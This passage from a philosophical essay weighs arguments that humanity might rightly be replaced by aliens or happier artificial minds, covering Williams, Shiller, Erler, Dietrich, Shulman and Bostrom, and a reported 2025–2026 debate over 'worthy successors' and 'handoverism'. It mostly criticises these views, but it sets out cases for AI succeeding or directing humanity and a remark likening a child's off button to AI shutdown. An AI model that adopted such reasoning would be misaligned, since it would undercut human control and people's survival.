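Singer and Savulescu both reply that Williams's argument works only against negative utilitarianism, which aims to reduce suffering and gives happiness no weight. They also count happiness, and they think there is enough of it to justify keeping the planet. Grau answers that Williams simplified on purpose. Grau cites the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would create a happy world if it required torturing one small child to death, and Alyosha says no. A sane observer might likewise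 refuse to let any amount of joy make up for the world's suffering.

Grau's reading explains the passage, but it doesn't make the argument sound. A man with a kidney stone may want the whole world to stop, but we don't take his wish as evidence about the world. If no amount of joy could make up for the suffering, the aliens would have to annihilate their own planet too. This conclusion is bleak but impartial, so it gives no reason to prefer aliens to humans.

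### The comparison with racism

Williams observes that racists and sexists have rarely offered race or sex as a reason in itself. When they had to justify themselves, they claimed that black people or women were less intelligent or less moral, and the claims were false. People who favour humans mostly make no such claims and treat "it's a human being" as a reason in itself.

Savulescu considers this difference an accident. A racist could treat race as a basic reason, and someone who favours humans could offer a bad justification, such as that only humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that Williams admits the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. This is a fair defence of what Williams wrote, but it doesn't answer Savulescu's worry, because a racist who gave up his false theories and just said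 "he's one of us" would be more honest but still a racist.

Williams also points out that the only question about animals is how we should treat them, whereas a white man who thinks this about people of other races is already prejudiced. This contrast doesn't apply to aliens, because they can reply to us. Loyalty to humanity therefore looks much more like ethnic loyalty in the alien story than in our treatment of animals. Williams seems comfortable with the likeness, noting that many people disapprove of such loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones.

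Alexander makes a similar comparison in *Should The Future Be Human?*. He asks whether a Native American who didn't want English colonists to wipe out Native Americans would be racist, and thinks that would be a very strange use of the word. He is surely right, but the resistance may be legitimate because the colonists are killing people, rather than because the victims are loyal to a race.

Reversing the roles helps to distinguish loyalty to humanity from a principle against killing or expelling innocent people. A few thousand gentle aliens land on an uninhabited island, and humans decide that the world would be better without them. If loyalty to humanity is a reason to drive out invaders, it seems to be some reason to help drive out these settlers too. The principle protects humans in the original story and the aliens in this one, which is what most of us would want.

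A loyalist can at least deny that she looks down on the aliens. According to *Slandering Speciesism*, people have thought that being human is sufficient for our moral status, but nobody has thought it necessary. They have always imagined other species they would recognise as moral equals, like the customers in the *Star Wars* cantina. This distinguishes loyalty to humanity from the kind of racism that ranks some people below others. It also makes resistance to the aliens harder to justify, because resisters can't say that an alien's death matters less than a human's.

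### Who counts as one of us

Savulescu calls species membership arbitrary, because it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. In one of his thought experiments, we discover that half the people on Earth are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, and he concludes that species doesn't matter to us.

Grau instead concludes that the concept that matters is the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than biology and doesn't depend on any genetic code. Our silicon neighbours would be human in that sense. He takes this reply from the philosophers Raimond Gaita and Cora Diamond. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau credits Patrone with a similar point.

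Savulescu also argues that removing feeding tubes from people with severe brain damage shows that we value persons and not humans as such. Grau doubts that removing a tube shows we don't value the patient's life. He also cites Diamond's observation that we don't eat our dead. A corpse has no rationality or self-awareness, so personhood can't be all that we respect.

The example seems right, but we would hardly eat a dead silicon neighbour either, or an alien who had lived next door for thirty years. Our respect for the dead may have more to do with the life we shared with them than with their species.

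Grau's defence therefore implies that aliens could become human. If people made of silicon are human because they live among us as we do, the same could become true of aliens, whose grandchildren might grow up here, speak our languages and bury their dead beside ours. Loyalty to humanity in this sense favours those who share our life over strangers. It need not favour one biological species over another, so it doesn't conflict with species-neutrality. Grau claims only that being human can matter morally. He leaves open when and how much, and allows that a non-human might have equal or higher status.

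### How much loyalty could justify

In *Bernard Williams*, a reminiscence of his former doctoral supervisor, the philosopher Jeff McMahan accepts that relationships can give us special reasons but argues that these are not enough to support Williams's position. A father may protect his own child before others, but his reason not to kill a stranger is hardly weaker than his reason not to kill his child.

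McMahan's point about meat-eating also applies to aliens. Loyalty might explain why a woman with one seat left in her car gives it to a human rather than an alien, but it wouldn't permit her to kill an innocent alien to save a human. Suppose the aliens are asleep in a ship that, unknown to them, will poison our air when it lands. If we may shoot the ship down, the reason doesn't seem to be that we are human and they aren't.

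McMahan adds that the strength of these reasons depends on the relationship. He puts belonging to the same species, like belonging to the same race, at the weak end of the scale, opposite being someone's parent. He calls this clear and gives little argument for it. Favouring a member of a group also differs from defending the group itself. A Basque may owe a Basque stranger almost nothing more than they owe anyone else, and still have good reason to fight for the survival of the Basque language. McMahan's scale measures ties between individuals, so it doesn't settle what people may do for a group that is about to disappear.

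Savulescu later gave loyalty a small role. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) return to Williams's burning building and put a benevolent extraterrestrial in one of the rooms. They think you must save the extraterrestrial, who is a person, if the other room holds a permanently unconscious human. If it holds a human person instead, they find it plausible that you may save the human. A shared history, rather than species membership as such, could justify this, because only humans took part in developing the abilities that set us apart from other animals.

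Pugh and colleagues consider these reasons to favor humans very weak. Perhaps the reasons count only once we have met our duties to non-human persons, so they can only break ties. If one human and two extraterrestrials were in the building, you would then have to save the extraterrestrials. By contrast, Pugh and colleagues think it plausible that you may save your drowning brother instead of two strangers. They also worry that even the weak version may be discrimination, since nobody could justify saving one stranger instead of two on the grounds that the one was of his own race.

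If loyalty to humanity only breaks ties between equally good outcomes, it can't justify resisting Williams's aliens, who think the universe would be much better off without us. Most people would still feel entitled to resist them, so either that feeling is mistaken or it rests on something other than loyalty.

### Resisting without appeal to species

In Alexander's essay, an alien fleet is coming to kill us for our resources, a less noble motive than that of Williams's visitors. Alexander imagines we might defeat the fleet with microbes or a computer virus, and he expects even Larry Page would side with the humans.

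Williams would call this an easy case, and he appeals to no right when we are attacked. Alexander also finds it easy, but because he appeals to the basic rights of life, liberty and property, which he distinguishes from fuzzier "human rights". He adds that aliens who want to kill us are not as superior as they think.

The same suspicion applies to Williams's benevolent aliens. If they are willing to kill billions of people, including babies who have never harmed anyone, it is hard to still call them fair-minded. People who reject loyalty to their species can therefore accept that they must argue from shared principles, because those principles could include a right not to be killed.

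Williams might answer that ordinary morality lets us kill in defence of others, and that the aliens regard humanity as a permanent danger. That could justify force against dangerous people, but not against a baby. Defence also permits only necessary force, and a civilisation that can cross interstellar space could probably contain us instead. Exile would be a harder case. If the aliens moved us all to a comfortable planet far from anyone we could hurt, we would keep our lives but lose our liberty and our home. People accept quarantines, so it isn't obvious that we could justifiably refuse.

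Savulescu also thinks that humans may resist. He compares the aliens to someone who tries to kill a deaf person for the sake of a better world, and agrees that the deaf person may fight back. But he defends this by appealing to self-interest, which he regards as a source of reasons independent of morality, so that people may sometimes have most reason to abandon their moral duty. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether an impartial morality permits resistance, and Savulescu answers that we may resist even if morality forbids it.

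Singer has used the same distinction. In a reply to another critic, described in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Peter Singer Under Fire*, he imagines Helen, who believes that morality requires her to give away most of her money. She gives a lot and spends the rest on hiking trips. Singer thinks that morality requires her to give more, but rationality does not. On this view, a human could agree that the aliens ought to win and still fight them without being irrational. The reviewer asks whether Helen gives morality enough weight, and the same question applies to the human. Singer has since come to believe, partly because of Parfit's arguments, that some reasons don't depend on our desires, so he may no longer be able to defend this view.

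The deaf person's case supports a better answer than Savulescu's. A hearing passer-by may step in and help because the victim has a right not to be killed. Neither self-interest nor group loyalty explains why he may, since his own life isn't in danger and he isn't loyal to deaf people. In the same way, aliens from a third planet could defend us without caring about humans in particular.

Some people who reject speciesism cannot appeal to an equal right to life. Savulescu holds that moral status comes in degrees, so smarter people have a stronger right to live. He also writes that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". This reasoning resembles the margin rule in Nozick's story, and sufficiently intelligent visitors could use it against us. On a threshold view, everyone above the threshold has the same right to life, so the visitors'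 intelligence gives them no advantage.

Alexander introduced the fleet to explain his attitude to artificial intelligence. He contrasts the conscious, art-loving individuals he could accept as successors with a "paperclip maximiser", an unconscious machine that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He doesn't expect acceptable successors to appear by default. Music, for instance, may be a by-product of how human brains work, and a system built only to pursue one goal might have no music.

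Even if AIs had all the qualities he hopes for, he would still feel some resistance to their replacing humanity, and the alien fleet example is meant to explain why. If everyone consented to the replacement, it would involve no force, so he would have little to object to, and the case would be different from Williams's.

### Would the aliens' victory be worse?

Even if we may fight the aliens, it doesn't follow that the world would be worse if they won. Philosophers of war often discuss a pilot in a just war who is about to bomb a weapons factory. The blast will kill the family next door, but the raid will save many more people than it kills. Some philosophers think the family may shoot the plane down if that is their only way to survive. Others disagree, but those who give the family this right don't have to say that more people should die in the war.

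Stirner's remark about the tiger suggests another counterexample. Suppose that humans and aliens both depend, through nobody's fault, on a machine that can keep only one of the two peoples alive, and that each side may fight for it. If a right to fight implied that the other side's victory would be worse, then an alien victory would be worse than a human one, and a human victory would be worse than an alien one. Both can't be true. (Someone might say that the two sides ought to draw lots and that neither may fight, but the factory example doesn't depend on symmetry.)

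One could object that violating rights itself makes an outcome worse. A welfarist can't say this unless the violation lowers somebody's well-being, but many other people can. To see how much it would explain, compare three histories. In R, humans resist and survive. In A, the aliens kill us, settle the Earth and live well. In B, a natural virus kills everyone who dies in A, just as quickly and painlessly, and the same aliens find the planet empty and live equally well there. Then

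V(R) − V(A) = [V(R) − V(B)] + [V(B) − V(A)].

The first bracket is the loss of everyone now alive and of all later human lives, minus the value of the aliens' lives here. The second is the badness of the aliens' wrongdoing, which is the only difference between A and B. If the wrongdoing counts as 5 and the aliens' gains exceed the human losses by 20, A is better than R by 15, though humans may still have every right to prevent A.

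Any extra value that a future has because its people are human could appear only in the first bracket, which also includes billions of early deaths. Someone who says that R is better than B may be counting only those deaths. Williams's resisters fight for humanity because it is theirs, so they don't need any claim about impersonal value.

A better test of species-neutrality would use a judge with nobody to defend, such as a historian of a third species living a million years later. She knows that either humans or aliens ended up with the Earth, but hasn't found out which. Neither species wronged the other, and in either case the same number died early and the survivors lived equally long and well. She may reasonably have no preference. If she hoped the survivors were human, and could give no reason except that they were human, she would be rejecting species-neutrality.

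## A painless handover to happier minds

Most reasons for resisting the benevolent aliens concern what they would do to people who are already alive, but in the handover case nobody does anything to those people. Shiller has given the fullest argument for such a handover, with artificial minds as the successors.

### From climate policy to replacement

Shiller makes two assumptions about these minds. The first is that we will be able to give them any morally relevant feature that natural minds have, including consciousness. These artificial minds could fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and enjoy a beautiful theorem. He argues that if neurons control what we do, and artificial parts can do what neurons do, then we could build something that behaves as we do, and it would be hard to deny that it feels as we do. He doesn't try to prove that machines can be conscious.

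The second assumption is that we could fairly easily leave out our own faults. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As a result we age and ache, want to be people we can't be, treat one another cruelly and distrust outsiders. Shiller sees no need to pass any of this on.

Neither assumption implies that anyone should make room for such minds, so Shiller relies on what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Under this principle, we should make the lives of later generations much better if we can do so with a "comparatively low" burden on ourselves, even if our choice changes who comes to exist.

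He derives it from a principle that more people already accept, the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. Under this principle, we should not improve our own well-being if doing so reduces the well-being of future generations by far more, even if our choice changes who they are. Large policies do change who will exist, because they affect who meets whom and when they have children. Suppose we go on burning coal, and people in 2200 live through terrible heat. Under a cleaner policy, different people would have existed, so none of the sufferers can complain that coal made their own life worse, but most of us still think it wrong to burn the coal.

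Shiller then argues that it is hard to accept the duty not to harm while rejecting the duty to benefit. He suspects that the distinction between harming people and failing to help them gets its appeal from the difference between intending an effect and foreseeing it, and neither of his principles is about intentions. The distinction between lowering people's well-being and failing to raise it doesn't apply when our choice determines who exists, because nobody's well-being then goes up or down. Suppose we must choose between one possible group whose lives would be worth 60 each and another whose lives would be worth 100. Choosing the first looks like a harm if the second group would exist in the normal course of events, and like a failure to help if the first would. Shiller doubts that there is a normal course when the whole future depends on our decision.

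He may be wrong about that in the handover case. People have always had children, and continuing to have them is a very clear example of a normal course.

Shiller's other argument is that if only harms counted, we could do hardly anything, because almost any important policy will harm some people in the far future and benefit others. This shows only that benefits have some weight, which could still be less than the weight of harms. If harms counted three times as much, a policy that did 10 units of harm would need more than 30 units of benefit, and plenty of policies could meet that standard. Even this weaker conclusion mostly supports Shiller's case, because he thinks artificial minds might have a perpetual utopia, and the benefits of that would be very large even if they counted for a third as much as harms.

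Shiller also compares his view with Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Savulescu had medical choices in human reproduction in mind, but Shiller thinks the principle also applies to artificial children, so we should choose one if it would have a better life than a biological child. He still prefers his own principle, because the benefits would go to every later generation, not just the next. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because Savulescu's parents have a child of their own whichever they choose. Shiller calls the artificial minds our "progeny", but someone who dislikes the handover may well deny that they would be our children.

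The rest of the argument concerns resources. Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and whatever sustains a human could sustain something else. Suppose a human life has well-being v₁ and uses resources c₁, while an artificial life has well-being v₂ and uses c₂. The resources then produce more well-being in artificial lives whenever

v₂/c₂ > v₁/c₁.

By this test, artificial minds no happier than we are could be preferable to us because they used fewer resources. Shiller's Artificial Replacement Thesis is stricter. It holds that once we can design creatures that have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction so that the resources go to them. In a footnote, he adds a stronger thesis that he finds about as plausible. It holds that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth, not just humans, both for this purpose and to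 end the suffering of wild animals.

### No force and no suicide

Shiller excludes force and suicide, and suggests instead that humans could make the next generation artificial, or that each human generation could be much smaller than the last. If each generation were half the size of the one before, humanity would disappear in about 33 generations, or some 800 years. A population shrinks at roughly that rate when women have one child each on average, and South Korea's fertility rate fell below that level in 2018.

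These limits remove the objections that made the aliens easy to resist. Nobody dies early, so nobody can appeal to a right not to be killed. No outsiders decide our fate, and we don't have to trust the judgment of beings prepared to kill babies. Williams's question about which side we are on is also much less persuasive here, because a loyal human would have to take sides against other humans who chose not to have children.

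But without force, extinction would be hard to reach. Suppose 99% of people agree to the handover and 1%, about 80 million people, refuse. If the refusers' population doubles every 25 years, it will reach eight billion in less than 170 years. Some of their children would presumably agree to the handover, but voluntary extinction still needs almost everyone to agree in every generation. If too many refuse, the others must either pressure them or accept that humanity will continue. Shiller thinks nobody should stop people from having natural children, so he would presumably accept it. The thought experiment avoids the problem by stipulating that everyone agrees.

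### Can the principle justify ending a species?

Shiller's Future Beneficence Principle weighs the well-being of those who come later against the burden on those alive now. Shiller supports it mostly with cases like climate policy, in which there will be more humans whatever we decide. If the end of a species or a way of life matters for some further reason, the principle could be right about climate policy but wrong about the handover.

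Suppose the people of a certain island are, for genetic reasons, far happier than everyone else and need half as much food. The rest of us could live out our lives in comfort, have no more children, and leave the land to the islanders' descendants. The Future Beneficence Principle seems to require this if we would sacrifice little. Most people would probably find this repellent, partly because it resembles eugenics, but also because they think existing peoples don't have to make way for happier ones, however many generations would benefit.

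Shiller could accept the conclusion about the islanders. Pointing out that no human population is so much happier than the rest wouldn't help him, because the case is hypothetical. If the conclusion is false, his principle needs an exception, and the exception can't depend on species, because the islanders are human. Someone who rejects the handover for the same reason she rejects the islanders' claim to the Earth may therefore be neutral between species.

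### What the last humans would lose

Shiller accepts that his principle supports extinction only if humans can die out in relative comfort. He sees no reason why the last generation must feel anguish and loneliness, since they would have the company of one another and of their artificial progeny.

Company doesn't make up for everything. Many people want children more than anything else, and much of what adults do makes sense only if someone will carry it on. A Welsh speaker who hopes the language will survive could teach it to a machine, and if the machine came to love it, she would lose rather little. But Shiller assumes only that we could make the successors happy, wise and kind, and they might still have no interest in Welsh.

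It is also unclear how small a loss must be to count as "comparatively low". Suppose each of eight billion people loses the equivalent of ten good years in the handover, or 80 billion good years in all. If there are eight billion successors, and each gets twice as much out of every year as a human would, they make up the loss within ten years. Even if the last human generation were wretched, the loss would be small compared with the gains over the next million years.

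If the principle compares costs and gains in this way, it gives the last humans almost no protection and becomes much harder to believe. If a low cost is one that people could bear without great sacrifice, the principle is more plausible, but Shiller then has to show that going without children would not be a great sacrifice. His insistence on comfort suggests that he intends the second reading. He says little to show that most people could go without children without great sacrifice, though people who never wanted them obviously could.

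### Imperfection, improvement and diversity

Some people think a good life needs difficulty, and that beings who were always healthy and rational would lack the depth of a human life. Shiller agrees that obstacles can make lives better, but thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery. Nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. If successors do need imperfections, Shiller argues, we can design them to die, to gamble, or to fail at love because of their insecurities.

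A man who discovered that his parents had arranged every setback in his life might feel cheated, and the successors might feel the same about us. But the designers could leave more to chance, as evolution did.

Shiller answers the objection that it would be better to improve humans than to replace them. He expects starting again to be easier, because nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair, and our characters come from complicated interactions between genes and surroundings. He adds that even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space. This second reply is stronger, because it would still apply if medicine cured everything.

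It is less obvious whether this is true. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is hard for a machine to beat. But humanity uses over 2,000 watts per person, including farming, heating and transport. An artificial mind could draw ten times as much power as a brain and still use only a tenth of what a person does.

Shiller also considers the value of diversity. We protect gorillas and giant pandas without thinking that their lives are better than ours, so perhaps our successors should keep humans around for the same reason. He accepts that a planet of identical blissful machines would lack something, but argues that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do. As for natural diversity, he notes that humans have destroyed much of it, and that an artificial population could use part of the Earth and give the rest back to nature. He adds that it may be unfair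 to create beings with worse lives just to make the world more varied. He would still allow a token number of humans to live in small communities, since he doubts that the value of preserving a species could require more.

The last two replies conflict. If it is unfair to create people with worse lives for the sake of diversity, it is also unfair to create the token humans. Shiller could answer that the token humans' lives would still be well worth living, but so would the lives of a much larger human population.

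The token population is still a useful addition to the thought experiment because it separates people who dislike the handover for different reasons. Suppose ten thousand contented humans remain in a few valleys. That would satisfy someone who only wanted there to be humans in the world, but someone who cared about our cities, universities and thousands of languages would have lost nearly all of it. The arrangement would only slightly reduce the total well-being that a utilitarian cares about. If artificial minds get ten times as much well-being as humans from the same resources, keeping 1% of the resources for humans reduces the total by 0.9%.

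### Reading the argument backwards

Shiller allows that readers may treat his argument as a reductio, in which an absurd conclusion shows that at least one assumption is false. He suggests they could deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had. He finds this reasonable, though it doesn't answer the moral question and a better understanding of minds might refute it. They could also hold that something valuable in us is irreplaceable, such as naturalness, which nothing we design could have. He thinks it ad hoc to treat naturalness as a chief virtue. Or they could deny that we owe much to future generations, but he calls that denial extreme.

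All of these ways of avoiding the conclusion are compatible with species-neutrality, even the appeal to naturalness, because the raccoon people would be as natural as we are.

It is hard to know which assumption to give up. Suppose the argument depends on five independent claims: the two assumptions, the principle, its application to whole species, and the low cost. Someone who is 90% sure of each should be at least 59% sure of the conclusion. If she can't give the conclusion more than 10%, her confidence in each claim has to fall to about 63%, assuming it falls evenly. But it need not, and she can't tell from the absurdity of the conclusion which claim is mistaken.

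Shiller makes the fair point that creatures attached to their own existence are poor judges of whether the conclusion is absurd. But a reader can partly correct for this attachment by imagining herself as one of the happy islanders, whose descendants would inherit everything. If she still thinks the rest of the world has no reason to make way for her people, self-interest doesn't explain her judgment.

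### Successors who feel nothing

Shiller sees replacement as an improvement, whereas Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, treat artificial successors as insurance. They believe that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve humanity. But if climate change or an incurable virus were about to wipe us out, they would want successors that could preserve some of that value, perhaps humanoid robots that had learned to imitate our most important characteristics. These successors should at least be "sentient (conscious) or rational", which would admit a rational machine with no experiences. They suggest that even such a machine could keep our knowledge for visitors from another planet.

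Creating successors in case humans die out is easier to justify than choosing to replace humans, as Shiller proposes. Such successors only have to make the world better than an empty one, not better than it would be with humans in it.

The philosopher Alexandre Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), doubts that unconscious heirs would achieve even that to any great extent. He also worries that people might do better to spend the money on preventing extinction. A rogue superintelligence might cause our extinction, and it could also take the computers that the heirs needed. A friendly AI strong enough to protect the heirs from it could presumably protect us as well.

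Erler considers whether we could become unconscious heirs ourselves. Suppose that beliefs, memories and desires are purely functional states, which a machine could have without feeling anything, and that a person survives wherever enough of these states continue. We could then survive as "AI zombies", and this might even be good for us if some goods, such as knowledge or the fulfilment of desires, don't depend on experience. Erler doubts these assumptions, and asks how many people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even one who could play the piano superbly or finish an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He also imagines a world run by systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which surpass all previous achievements in every science and art without any conscious observer.

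The sleepwalker example is convincing about what people want for themselves. The AlphaZero world is slightly less decisive, because someone in Parfit's second group, which cares about "ideal goods", might see a little value in a brilliant proof that no conscious being ever reads. But it is hard to see much value in such a world. A just community, for instance, seems to need members whom injustice could hurt.

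Preferring humans to unconscious machines is consistent with species-neutrality. If there could be unconscious humans who behaved exactly as we do, a world full of them would seem as empty as a world full of unconscious machines.

In a thought experiment, we can stipulate that the successors are conscious and happy, so objecting that robots feel nothing changes the question. In a real decision, people would have to choose without knowing whether the successors would be conscious. Let q be the chance that they are, and suppose that an unconscious future is worth nothing. As before, F is the value of the human future and G is the value of the successors' future if they are conscious and happy. Replacing humans then has an expected value of qG, compared with F for keeping them. If G is ten times F, replacement has the higher expected value whenever q is above 10%.

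Even if replacing humans now would meet that standard, waiting could be better. Suppose q is 50%. Replacing humans now is worth 5F on average. If we wait a thousand years, find out for certain whether the successors would be conscious, and replace ourselves only if they would, the average is almost 5.5F. The delay loses very little value, since a thousand years is a millionth of the billion years that Parfit had in mind. So even people who accept all of Shiller's moral claims should wait if they expect to learn more.

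If nobody can ever find out whether the machines feel anything, waiting achieves nothing. A token human population would then make more sense as insurance than as a contribution to diversity. Keeping 1% of the resources for humans lowers the expected value from 5F to 4.96F, but somebody would still be there to enjoy the world if the machines in fact feel nothing. Lavazza and Vilaça want the opposite kind of insurance, artificial heirs in case humans die out.

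The successors might also be conscious and miserable. Their cheerful conversation would be poor evidence against this, because we could train a machine to sound cheerful whatever it felt.

### Dietrich's nicer machines

The philosopher Eric Dietrich argued for replacement ten years before Shiller, in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), but he is less concerned with how happy machines would be than with how badly humans behave. He writes that we are causing a mass extinction and that we rape, murder and abuse one another. He thinks evolution explains much of this. For example, children with stepfathers face a higher risk of abuse, which he compares to a new dominant male langur monkey killing his predecessor's infants. He concludes that education won't cure us. Since our art and science are worth preserving, he thinks we should build machines that have only our good qualities, call them *Homo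 sapiens* 2.0, and then "exit, stage left".

Like the aliens Williams imagined, Dietrich concludes that our faults are beyond reform, but the evidence for this is weak. Evolved tendencies can still respond to laws and upbringing. Homicide rates in western Europe have fallen by more than 90% since the late Middle Ages, far too quickly for genetic change to explain the decline.

Dietrich spends more time on an objection he calls Weinberg's Problem, after the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more pointless it seems. The machines would inherit our science, so they would never have mistaken thunder for Thor's hammer. Without awe or mystery, they might go on being good but produce no art and no deep science.

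Dietrich replies that philosophy would give the machines plenty to wonder at. They would still not know why consciousness exists or what makes an action right, and they would read Aristotle as a colleague, as we do. This answers the worry about awe if the machines are conscious, as Dietrich assumes. An unconscious machine trained on our books could write movingly about consciousness but would feel no awe.

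### The succession debate of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. When the former congressman Brad Carson said that AI should be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that.

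Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further than we can, and experience kinds of bliss and value that we can't imagine, he thinks we should let it. But a torch can light another torch and go on burning, so the image supports creating happy minds, and it supports replacing humans only if there isn't enough fuel for both. Shiller has an argument about scarce resources. Faggella would need a strong one, since he is thinking about the whole universe and scarcity is harder to establish at that scale.

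Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. If this means that things are good only when they are good for someone, then the lives of happy AIs can be good too, because they are good for the AIs. If it means that things are valuable only from some valuer's point of view, then humans may favour their own kind, but so may AIs, much as in Williams's view. On either reading, she gives humans a reason to stay but doesn't show that a world with humans has more impersonal value.

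Samuel also quotes a researcher at a major AI company who is content for humans not to survive at all, because AIs have learned from human writing and so the human spirit will live on in them. Like Levy, the researcher appeals to continuity. The argument depends on what the AIs do with what they have learned, since libraries also contain human writing and few people would say that humanity had survived if only its libraries had.

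Other defenders of succession say less about happiness. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026), an essay by Ginevra Davis, discusses Elon Musk's 2014 remark that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. (A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main system.) Davis embraces the role. "Man evolved to mine the silicon," she writes, a line Teslo quotes with dismay in *Handing over humanity* (2026). Musk has since recast his warning as a possible success, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), though he still has concerns about AI safety. Evolution has no purposes, so it can't have assigned humans the one Davis describes. Even if humans were certain to produce superintelligence, it wouldn't follow that the result would be good.

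The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, compares AIs to children. In an interview summarised in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* (2025), he asked whether parents would want a button that could turn their child off. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he began by saying that there is nothing sacred about human DNA. A person who accepts species-neutrality can agree with him about DNA and still oppose wiping out humanity. Similarly, a parent who would never want such a button can still object to being killed by their child.

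The sharpest recent attack on these views is AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). It distinguishes utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, from accelerationists, who want more intelligence, complexity and use of energy. The successors accelerationists want need not be happy or even conscious. The essay cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 5% of AI professionals accept human extinction because they think AI will be fitter for survival, and about 10% because they think it will be morally superior. These are his own guesses, though he works in the field.

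AI Frontiers argues that the utilitarians are the greater danger because they are impartial between species. If AIs could turn resources into pleasure far more efficiently than we can, they would be what critics of utilitarianism call "utility monsters", with a claim on everything. But a utilitarian would give everything to the happy islanders, who are human, for the same reason. The conclusion comes from counting only total well-being, which someone can reject while remaining impartial between species.

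The essay also criticises a compromise, which it attributes to Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, that would give such AIs 99.99% of resources and humans the other 0.01%. It describes this as leaving humans in a terrarium, though the human share could still be large, since 0.01% of the stars in the Milky Way is at least ten million. Its better argument is that nobody can control the future so precisely, and that a utilitarian who had to choose would almost certainly choose the AIs.

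As an alternative, it recommends Eigenism, under which people care about others' well-being in proportion to how closely they are connected to them. This doesn't clearly avoid replacement. Suppose someone gives an AI's well-being a thousandth of the weight of a human's. If the AIs' total well-being would be a million times ours, it would still count a thousand times as much. To rule out replacement, an Eigenist has to give the AIs no weight or limit how much distant well-being can count. Eigenism's reasons are also agent-relative, so an AI that adopted it would care most about other AIs and would be right to do so by Eigenism's own standard.

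Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term "AI successionism" hides a second view. Many people in the technology industry reject succession by separate AIs but want to upload their minds or merge with machines, so that transformed versions of us replace our biological species. Torres considers this another form of pro-extinctionism. The difference between the two proposals matters a good deal to anyone who cares about continuity, because an upload might remember being human and Shiller's successors would not.

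The word "handover" also has a second meaning. Teslo uses "handoverism" for the view that humans should survive but let a benevolent AI direct their future. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a view of this kind was common inside Anthropic. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied the same day that humans should "surrender human free will". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that most AI companies know the idea is unpopular but have no better plan, and that the only real alternative is not to build superintelligence. Under handoverism, people would keep their lives and their children but lose their say in where civilisation goes, much as they would under Williams's managerial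 aliens. Someone could hate this prospect without objecting to Shiller's, or the reverse.

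## Whether a welfare-based theory can reject complete replacement

A welfarist has fewer ways to object to the handover than other people do, because she can't say that humanity, its languages or its history has value for its own sake. If she thinks a world with some humans is better than a world with none, the difference has to come from how much well-being the two worlds contain or from who has it.

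### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

In 1974 Nozick imagined "utility monsters", who gain far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. Utilitarianism seems to require us to sacrifice ourselves to them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss Parfit's reply that a life millions of times as good as the best human life is hard to imagine, but we can easily imagine millions of extra people, and large enough numbers raise the same problem.

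Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could outnumber us and live better lives than we do. They find the word "monster" offensive and prefer "super-beneficiary", meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources. They describe nine ways digital minds could become so efficient. For example, fast hardware could fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. The energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Evolution may also have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much. A designer could make pleasures as intense as the worst pains. If well-being consists in satisfied desires, a designer could also give a mind desires that are easily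 satisfied, such as the desire that at least fourteen stars exist.

One of the nine ways is fast reproduction. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this conflates how many digital minds there are with how much each gets out of a resource. A billion digital minds could outweigh one human even if none of them got more out of a resource than a human does. The objection is fair, but a total utilitarian would accept replacement for either reason.

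### Beneficent Replacement

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, asks whether a welfarist who thinks we should always bring about the best outcome can reject replacement. He doesn't think either view is obviously true, but he would like people who hold them to be on "Team Humanity" too. He supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten "supers", each with 100 times the human's well-being. He then states a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, under which a population containing a happy human is worse than an otherwise identical population with ten such supers in that human's place.

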